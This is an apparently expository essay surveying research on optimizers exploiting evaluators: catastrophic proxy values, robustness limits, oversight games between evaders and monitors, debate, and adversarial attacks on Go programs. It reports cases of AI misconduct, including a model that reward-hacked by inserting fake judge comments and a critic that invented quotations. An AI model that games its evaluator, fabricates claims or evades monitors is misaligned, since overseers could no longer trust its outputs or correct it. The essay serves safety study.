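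Kwa and colleagues ran a guided search on the larger reward model for 1,000 steps, which took about eight hours. It found a string with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the underlying language model, so random sampling would need something like 10⁵⁸² attempts to find it. In this case the reward was only 2.24, against a typical 0.33. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the underlying model and gain about 0.02 in average reward.

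### Whether accuracy can rule out disaster

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether an evaluator could be accurate enough to have no blind spots. In its hypothetical setup, researchers deploy an agent only if its values pass a test of closeness to human values. The paper calls values *catastrophic* if every optimizer that pursues them, from any starting point, drives true value to its lowest possible level as the optimizer's power grows.

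Cross and colleagues' smallest example is a railway junction with two switches. People rate three of the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and they rate the fourth, which makes two trains collide, 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the collision 1.0 will therefore choose the collision. With more switches, the collision can be a vanishingly small share of all the settings, and the agent will still choose it. For a world that varies continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic values pass the test if it tolerates any error, however small. Roughly, the proof takes the true values and adds a spike at the worst state that is too thin for the test to detect.

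The proof shows that such values exist, but not how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues call their spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Quantifying this would require knowing which functions training tends to produce. The lack of that knowledge also weakened Yudkowsky's count of possible categories.

Cross and colleagues also consider a more natural failure that doesn't require a spike, in which an agent cares about everything people care about but trades one thing off against another at the wrong rate. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, and ends up serving as many bad meals as it can. Such an agent won't choose an option if another is better in every respect, which is some protection. But among the remaining options, it may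 choose the extreme that people like least.

One possible response is to limit optimization, for example with *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary options instead of taking the best. In the example where 1 plan in 10,000 exploits a blind spot, choosing from the top 1% selects an exploit at most 1% of the time, however many plans the computer examines. The chosen plan is worth about 58.8 points on average, slightly more than the best of a hundred plans. The drawback is that a longer search no longer improves the result.

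Restricting the policies an optimizer can choose from can also help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems of Skalse and colleagues about proxies that an optimizer can't exploit, and corrects the second. Over a large enough range of policies, the only useful unexploitable proxies rank policies exactly as the true reward does. But for almost any finite list of policies, there is a useful unexploitable proxy that doesn't match the true reward's ranking exactly, though someone would still have to find it without knowing the true reward.

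### How much the designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about human preferences before the agent could safely maximize an objective based on that information.

In their model, a true reward gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1, but it is too complicated to write down. The designer sends a message about it, such as a set of human choices, and the agent constructs a proxy reward from the message. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and follows whatever policy has the highest expected proxy reward. *Mutual information*, in bits, measures how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. It can't exceed the length of a fixed-length message, so a proxy that needs a billion bits needs a message of at least a billion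 bits. Enlarging the evaluator doesn't get round this, since a bigger network can only extract what the message contains. (For a language model, the message would arguably include everything its training text reveals about what people want, which is a great deal.)

Marklund and colleagues define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two values. The *contemporary value* is the best expected performance of an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer. Such an agent is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The *primordial value* is the best expected performance of an agent that understands the world perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to human preferences. Marklund and colleagues take this value to be near zero, because the agent will rearrange everything to suit that reward.

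The theorem rests on two independence assumptions. Each outcome's true reward is a separate draw from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. And what the agent is able to bring about has nothing to do with how good it is. To reach the threshold T, the proxy must then carry at least

(1/p) · D(T ‖ b)

bits. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. The number b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability b. D grows with the number of bits it takes to point to one safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will turn out to be possible, so the message has to include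 a long list of alternatives.

With T at 0.5 and b at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the bound is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is too little to be a concern. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains an energy grid's software, a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and the list might need millions or billions of entries. Whether the theorem is alarming depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

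The assumption of separate draws is also hard to accept for human wellbeing. If residents suffer when one plan cuts them off from their friends, they will probably suffer under thousands of similar plans, and an evaluator is meant to learn such patterns. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem that groups outcomes of equal value. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance that at least one outcome in a group is possible. They argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, assuming that similar outcomes are either all possible or all impossible. But if a group contains ten billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, at least one almost certainly will be, and the multiplier shrinks from a billion to about one. The real world is presumably somewhere between these two cases.

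A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. For any limit on the message, some proxy within that limit and some level of optimization pressure give a better result than the contemporary value, as long as the uninformed policies aren't all equally good. This matches the rise before the fall in the table of blind spots. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to find the right level of pressure, and a designer who can't measure true value has no obvious way to tell when to stop optimizing.

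Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later replaced the primordial value. They call their earlier approach "problematic" because its validity depends on what an agent with unrelated goals would in fact do to the world, which isn't obvious. The new definition uses a *baseline value*, what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and an *orthogonal value*, the value of a history of the world that has a very short description and no connection to human preferences. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

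V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

for a chosen η between 0 and 1. A robot that knocks over a vase falls just short of the baseline, which is bad but not catastrophic. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, a typical orthogonal history is a world of randomly scattered blocks, and an agent is catastrophic to the extent that it undoes what people have built. For the town, the baseline would be keeping the present layout. The plan with the towers would fall below it, but it would leave people with homes, a clinic and a park, so its η might be fairly low.

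### When the objective can change

The most important assumption is that the designer fixes the proxy once, before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues call this "clearly not optimal". The designer could correct the agent while watching it act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn preferences from its surroundings.

In the simplest version of their model, the multiplier 1/p arises because the designer has to prepare for every world the agent might find itself in. Once the agent knows which world it is in, it can ask about the options that exist there, and the requirement could fall from 4 billion bits to about 4. The town's planner, for instance, might show residents the three plans it is considering instead of relying on a survey that covers every conceivable town. The people answering would need to understand the options.

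But a correction has to arrive before the harm is done. If developers retrain an evaluator once a year while a planner searches against it every day, the evaluator is a fixed objective for most of the year. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would avert catastrophe, and how far their results apply to systems that stop learning before deployment, which don't explicitly maximize anything after that.

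### The extra data and size that robustness needs

How practical it is to remove blind spots by retraining depends partly on how much data and how large a model it takes. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) work out how much data is needed for a very simple task, in which a classifier must tell which of two overlapping bell-shaped clouds a list of d numbers came from. They set the overlap so that one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. But if an attacker can shift every number by up to a small constant ε, any learning method needs on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For inputs of a million numbers, √d is 1,000.

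A single example gives a very noisy estimate of the cloud's center. On an ordinary input, the noise in the different numbers mostly cancels out, but an attacker can shift every number slightly in the direction of its noise, so the errors add up. The only way to get rid of the noise is to average more examples. This limit holds for any learning method, however sophisticated.

The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs made of plus and minus ones, where rounding each number to the nearer of the two removes the attacker's shifts and the need for extra examples. This may be why handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, are comparatively easy to defend. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, their network fitted the training images even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one.

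Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, found that much of the extra data needs no labels. They split robust error into a part that depends on the correct answers and a part that depends only on whether the learner's answers stay the same when inputs change slightly. The learner can check the second part on unlabeled examples. This would help the town, where surveys are expensive and draft plans cost almost nothing, but it requires knowing which changes to a plan leave residents' wellbeing the same, and no one knows that. Progress might also be uneven. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in some simple models, additional data widens the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it.

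A model generally needs about n parameters to fit n examples. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that it needs about nd parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in the data, to fit noisy examples closely without ever changing its output abruptly. If a model with p parameters fits such examples closely, the steepest slope in its output is at least on the order of √(nd/p). The proof assumes noise in the labels, parameters of limited size, and data distributed roughly like a high-dimensional bell curve.

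The spike of Cross and colleagues is not smooth. If a score can't change faster than a certain rate, a tall spike has to be wide, so tests are more likely to hit it. But a region half as wide as the whole space in each of 100 dimensions fills less than one part in 10³⁰ of that space, so even a smooth evaluator can have blind spots that random tests will almost never find.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate, in a passage they call highly speculative, that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The theorem shows that size is necessary for robustness, but not that it is sufficient. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to classifiers that jump between answers, and find that wider networks keep ordinary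 images further, on average, from the boundary between answers. An optimizer, however, would look for the places where that distance is shortest.

### Evaluators with less computing power than the optimizer

An evaluator that has to score a million plans can't spend long on each. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that speed alone can be a weakness in filters that screen what goes into or comes out of a language model. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, then for some models there are harmful requests that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open, so the model has time to open them but the filter doesn't.

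Giving the filter more computing power than the model defeats this construction, but Ball and colleagues have another result about filtering outputs. For any model, they can construct a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm by which all the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than either model. The filter can't consult the standard directly. A wellbeing evaluator is in a similar position, because it has to predict harm that will only show up once people live with the plan.

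Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat every efficient outside filter. They conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so outside filters can't make it safe, but this is broader than their theorems support. They accept that the models they construct may be contrived. A planner in training would be unlikely to find a time-lock puzzle by trial and error, because partial progress toward one earns no credit that could guide the search. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case.

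### An evaluator that keeps growing

Most of these results assume a fixed evaluator while the optimizer gets stronger. When both improve, the danger falls only if the evaluator's blind spots become rarer faster than the optimizer's effective search expands.

The theorems give neither rate. Bubeck and Sellke's result comes closest because it relates a model's smoothness to its size, but a smoother evaluator may still be wrong about what people need. A larger evaluator might also make different kinds of errors. Its errors might have lighter tails, or the remaining ones might be concentrated on the strange plans that only a strong optimizer proposes. Its score might no longer rise gradually towards an exploit, which would make even fairly common blind spots hard to find on purpose. These are facts about trained systems and have to be measured.

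## Who gains when evaluator and optimizer both grow stronger

Armies and computer-security teams also have to plan for opponents that grow as fast as they do. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how an attacker's prospects change when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. They modelled land invasions and attacks through undiscovered software flaws. In both models, these increases help the attacker while spending is low and the defender once it is high enough.

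### Why growth can favor attack first and defense later

For example, an attacker can go around a wall that covers only half of a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

In the software model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D and repairs them. Both search at random and independently. On average, the attacker ends up with

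A · (N − D) / N

flaws that still work. If the program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker has 90 working flaws. If each finds 500, the figure rises to 250, but at 900 each it is back to 90, and at 1,000 it is zero. Two small random searches rarely turn up the same flaws, whereas two nearly complete ones can hardly avoid it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in other conflicts if a defender who fully covers a point can hold it, and can eventually cover every point. Missile defense probably doesn't meet both conditions. If every interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, doubling the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. A ship can't prevent this by surrounding itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. More spending on both sides would then keep favoring the attacker.

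### What carries over to an evaluator

Developers who look for exploits in an evaluator and retrain it on them are like defenders who look for flaws in a program and fix them. But the developers may have a harder time than software defenders in reaching the stage where growth on both sides helps them.

The formula gives the number of exploits the attacker has, but the planner needs only one. Suppose both sides have found 999 of the 1,000 flaws. One flaw is still unrepaired, and the attacker has a 99.9% chance of knowing about it. With equal spending, the attacker is almost certain to have a working exploit until the defender has found every flaw.

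The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but retraining an evaluator to mark down one bad plan could make it overrate another. Retraining could also correct the scores of thousands of similar plans at once, so N should count the different kinds of mistake, which might be far fewer than the bad plans. Nobody knows this number for any large evaluator. Developers can also only repair flaws they recognize. A tester who breaks into a program knows that it has a flaw, but an exploit of a wellbeing evaluator looks like an excellent plan.

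*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cyberattacks against organizations, points out that the result matters in practice only if the defender invests. A town that pays for a faster planner every year but keeps the same evaluator gets none of the later benefit.

The model may understate how well evaluators do, because it assumes that the two sides search for flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Developers can encourage this overlap by using a copy of the planner to search for exploits.

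An evaluator might miss a fixed share of exploits, such as one in a hundred. A planner that proposes ten times as many exploits will then get ten times as many past it, even though spending on scoring has also risen tenfold. In that case, extra computing power helps only if it is used to check each plan more thoroughly.

### How fast the cost of an exploit has to rise

Suppose the cost of fooling an evaluator is proportional to D^α, where D is now the amount spent on defending it. If α is one half, the cost grows as the square root of the spending. After ten doublings, the evaluator's budget is 1,024 times larger, but fooling the evaluator costs only 32 times as much. If the optimizer's budget has also doubled ten times, it can afford 32 times as many exploits as before. An exploit that originally cost ten times the optimizer's budget becomes affordable at the seventh doubling.

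The table shows how much the outcome depends on the exponent. In every row, the optimizer's budget grows 1,024-fold, and an exploit initially requires ten times the optimizer's starting budget. The middle columns assume the evaluator's budget also grows 1,024-fold.

| Exponent α | Growth in the cost of an exploit | Final cost, in optimizer budgets | Evaluator growth needed to stay at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
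| 0.5 | 32-fold | 0.3 | about 1,000,000-fold |
| 0.75 | 181-fold | 1.8 | about 10,000-fold |
| 1 | 1,024-fold | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| 1.5 | 32,768-fold | 320 | about 100-fold |

If the exponent is 1, equal growth doesn't change the relative position of the evaluator and the optimizer. If it is above 1, the evaluator pulls ahead even if its developers spend somewhat less than the optimizer's. If it is below 1, the evaluator's developers have to outspend the optimizer's by a growing margin to keep up.

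The exponent can change as spending grows. In the software model, an attacker has to find N/(N − D) flaws to expect one that works. With 1,000 flaws, raising D from 100 to 200 increases this number by only an eighth, from 1.11 to 1.25. Raising D from 450 to 900 increases it from 1.8 to 10. Both steps double the defender's effort, but the exponent is well below 1 in the first and well above 1 in the second. Researchers can estimate the exponent from attacks on language classifiers of different sizes, but only over the range of sizes they have tried.

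### The optimizer's advantages and the replies to them

The optimizer starts searching for the evaluator's mistakes after developers finish training the evaluator. Developers can retrain the evaluator on the mistakes the optimizer found, but if the optimizer then resumes its search, it can find mistakes in the retrained version too. The evaluator gets the last move only if a newly trained version judges the final plan and the optimizer can't respond.

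A single exploit can also spread to nearly all of a model's outputs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes a model trained to solve mathematics problems by earning the approval of a weaker judge model. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

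Several evaluators might catch what one misses if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports on 83 cases in which a grading model called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three strong language models matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them. If some of the reference labels were wrong, the judges were more accurate than this suggests. None of the juries the researchers tried clearly beat its most accurate member.

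The optimizer can also query the evaluator many times, though on some tasks it needs only a few queries to exploit the evaluator's errors. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a safety research group, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write solutions to programming problems and a weaker model score them. As the number of candidates rose from one to 20, the top-rated solutions scored higher but were correct less often. Choosing the best of 20 candidates applies at most about 2 nats of optimization pressure. But on a set of visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

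Developers could keep the evaluator private so that the planner can't query it. But reinforcement learning requires scores, so the planner would have to train on a different evaluator and be tested on the private one only at the end. If the town sends rejected plans back for another attempt, each rejection gives the planner information about the private evaluator. An exploit of the public evaluator may also work on the private one, just as adversarial images that fool one network often fool another.

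Giving the evaluator more time to think seems to help. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the model in training learned to fool it faster. But letting the judge reason at length is not enough by itself. In the original runs, where it could do so, its written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 as the solutions it was reading changed, and its checks became more superficial.

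Another reply is that checking is easier than producing, so an evaluator can be less capable than the optimizer and still catch it. But when *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used language models to look for shortcuts in solutions to hard science problems, the judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. Checking every step doesn't solve this, because every step in a shortcut can be correct. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly halving an interval, without doing any of the mathematical analysis the problem was meant to test.

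Finally, developers can build the evaluator from the same model as the optimizer, so that it has everything the optimizer has learned and improves whenever the optimizer does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, but also become better critics. The evaluator may share the optimizer's blind spots, though, and it still has to convey what it has learned to whoever makes the decision. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for persuading a weaker judge of the correct verdict.

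### Oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side, the evader, tries to get something past the other, the monitor. They used the games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* to estimate which side gains more from general ability. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings follow the Elo system used in chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then calculated from the game results how good each model was as an evader and as a monitor.

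When both sides gain general ability equally, the advantage shifts toward the side whose skill at the game rises faster with that ability. Suppose 100 points of general ability add 50 points to a model's rating as a monitor and 100 to its rating as an evader. If the two sides start level and each gains 400 points of general ability, the monitor falls 200 points behind, and its chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%. The monitor's rating rose faster than the evader's in three of the four games, so equal growth would favor the monitor in those three and the evader in the fourth.

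The results are less encouraging when the evader is ahead. Engels and colleagues used the fitted ratings to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one with a 400-point lead in general ability. They allowed for a chain of overseers, in which the trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, that model checks the next, and every check has to succeed. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden culprit, and about 10% in two of the other games. It generally fell further as the gap widened.

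The fourth game was debate, where two models argue opposite answers to a question and a third model judges. Success there was 51.7%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. More hopefully, models with more general ability were better judges but not better at misleading a judge. This was true on three of the four sets of questions. On the other, neither skill changed much with general ability.

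These models, none newer than early 2025, were following instructions to evade a monitor and had not been trained against it. A planner trained for thousands of steps against one evaluator may be much better at fooling it than its general rating suggests. A gap in ratings also doesn't show whether a judge fails because it is weak or because its opponent is stronger. Wang's training runs separate these two explanations.

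### Whether debate lets a weaker judge keep up

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a training method. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. According to OpenAI's description, the debaters can narrow a disagreement to simpler and simpler factual disputes until the judge can settle one directly. For example, if one system argues that a town plan cuts residents off from the hospital and the other denies it, the argument might come down to whether a bus will cross a certain bridge. If lies are harder to defend than the truth, the judge gets help that improves along with the optimizer.

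Kenton and colleagues tested this in training. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a solution to a mathematics problem, then criticized it in a separate role. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the answer was correct, and its votes divided the reward between the two roles. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

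The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one, when its approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the model trained on the answer key. The critic's gain in peak accuracy is small, but the model with a critic also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more when there is no answer key to show when to stop.

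Debate also partly made up for a weaker judge. A single critique gave less protection when the judge couldn't reason before deciding, but letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge reached with a critique alone.

However, the critic is an optimizer too. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think debate training without some such restriction will probably end with models exploiting the judge. But a short limit makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake. Against the weaker judge, the critic also invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

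Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic is useful, using five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Compared with letting the stronger model argue for its own answer unopposed, adding a critic made the judge more accurate in three of the five pairs, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In one of these pairs, the debater could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%, so a large gap in ability didn't prevent debate from helping. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also became much less likely to check anything themselves once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic adds little when the judge already knows as much or only summarizes what the critic said.

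It is less clear whether the critic has to train alongside the optimizer. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, adding an ordinary critic removed the harm from picking the best of 20 programming solutions, and selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear difference. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn during training gave no benefit. These results may be consistent, because thousands of training steps apply far more optimization pressure than a choice among 20 answers, and the optimizer might need that pressure to find a way past a fixed critic.

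People may benefit more from debate than weaker AI judges do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known questions about science and technology. They arranged the questions so that about half of the judges would start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI advocate did not raise it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI judges started out far more accurate, so they had less room to improve. A weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

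The debaters in that experiment were not trained to exploit people's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer with debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to information from early in the debate. Among 369 participants, the rewrites moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models. An optimizer might therefore find arguments that work on people by testing them only on AI judges.

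Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when a question, unlike a mathematics problem or the mystery in a detective story, has no objective answer. Two systems debating a town plan could settle whether the bus crosses the bridge. But they might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a better clinic makes up for losing one's neighbours, leaving the judge to decide how much the clinic and the neighbours each matter.

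## Go programs beaten by opponents weaker than themselves

The rules of the board game Go settle who has won, so nobody has to weigh one kind of benefit against another, as they would when judging wellbeing. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Computer programs overtook the best human players about ten years ago. Yet in 2022 KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, lost almost every game to an opponent that human amateurs could beat.

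### How KataGo plays

KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network estimates each side's chance of winning from a position and suggests promising moves. The search follows possible continuations, uses the network to rate the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best results. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, each of which adds about one future position that KataGo examines before it moves. The network learned from games against itself, by adjusting its estimates towards the actual winner and its suggestions towards the moves that the search rated best. Without search, the 2022 network played about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players, and with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any person.

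KataGo's network acts as an evaluator by estimating KataGo's chance of winning. An exploit is a position that the network rates as nearly won when KataGo is about to lose. KataGo's own search favors positions the network rates highly, so an opponent may only need to make an exploit reachable.

### Training against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, the attacker, to find these positions. The attacker started with random parameters and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. While planning a move, it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't read the network's parameters. An untrained network would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the researchers began with early, weak versions. As the attacker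 started to win, they moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

The first attacker won by tricking KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and at that point the strict scoring rules for computer Go still gave the attacker more points. The attacker won 99.9% of these games after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule about when KataGo may pass. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, and the researchers trained another one against the patched program.

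Training the second attacker took the equivalent of running one V100, a data-center GPU, for about 2,200 days, or roughly 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% of 50 games at a million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Searching about 2,400 times as much raised KataGo's share of wins only from 3% to 28%.

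### The ring

In Go, a player captures a whole group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In what researchers call the *cyclic attack*, the attacker first places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring and gradually fills the empty points beside it. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere because its network usually estimates a more than 99% chance of winning. That estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring, and losing so many stones at once decides the game.

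Apart from this trick, the attacker plays so badly that amateurs beat it. People can also learn the trick. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

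Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both stronger than any human. People have used the cyclic attack to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. These separately trained programs seem to have learned similar wrong concepts of a safe group, much as image networks share patterns that people don't use.

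KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested in a discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network may have learned to judge whether a group is safe by a simple method that passes information about empty points from stone to stone. This would work in more than 99.9% of cases, and rings are so rare in self-play that training did little to push the network towards a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. If so, an evaluator that was right more than 99.9% of the time on this question still lost nearly every game to an opponent that sought out the exceptions.

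### Retraining on hand-made positions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each defended network. The table shows the results of these attacks and of the earlier ones by Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation, including that of any earlier attackers it was developed from, as a percentage of the total for the network it attacked. The first row has 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimated KataGo's training computation to be higher.

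| Network attacked | Attack | Attacker's wins | Wins against more search | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | Cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| May 2023, hand-made positions | Cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 91% at 512 | much lower | 6% |
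| May 2024, hand-made positions and earlier attacks | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of defense | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defense | Cyclic, first outside attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine rounds of defense | Cyclic, second outside attacker | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | not listed | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

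Wu introduced the first defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu explained that most of the early improvement was in positions a few moves from the capture. A careful attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable long before it happened. But by May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the new network, and it won almost half its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring.

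By December 2023 KataGo had had more than twice as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues beat the December network with another ring, and also with a new method they called the *gift attack*. Go has a rule against recreating an earlier whole-board position. The attacker arranges its stones so that KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, after which KataGo needs to capture one back. The rule forbids that recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives.

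Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of this research, Wu called the gift attack a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring attack. The same shape is common in ordinary games and nearly always harmless. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change with the version of the repetition rule in force, so the network had apparently not learned that the rule could matter there.

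In February 2024 Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days against the May 2024 network, which took less than 1% of the computation used to train that network. The attacker won 56% of its games even when the network used 65,536 visits. In this series, more training on rings didn't steadily lower the success of new attacks, although the researchers didn't train every attacker for equally long.

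Wu thinks the number of different ring positions is enormous. They vary in the ring's size, whether it encloses a safe space of its own, what is inside it and how many empty points each group has left. An attacker that finds one weakness is under little pressure to find others, so each attack gives developers examples of only a small part of the problem. A person sees all these positions as the same trick, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the rest.

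### Nine rounds of attack and defense

In the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained the 2022 network against the latest attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this nine times. In the defense rounds, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve the network's general skill. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But it was weaker than the original 2022 network in ordinary play, losing 66% of their games with 4,096 visits each, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the longer version of the paper.

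The ninth attacker, trained after the last defense round, still won 42% of games against an opponent using 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against opponents using at most 512.

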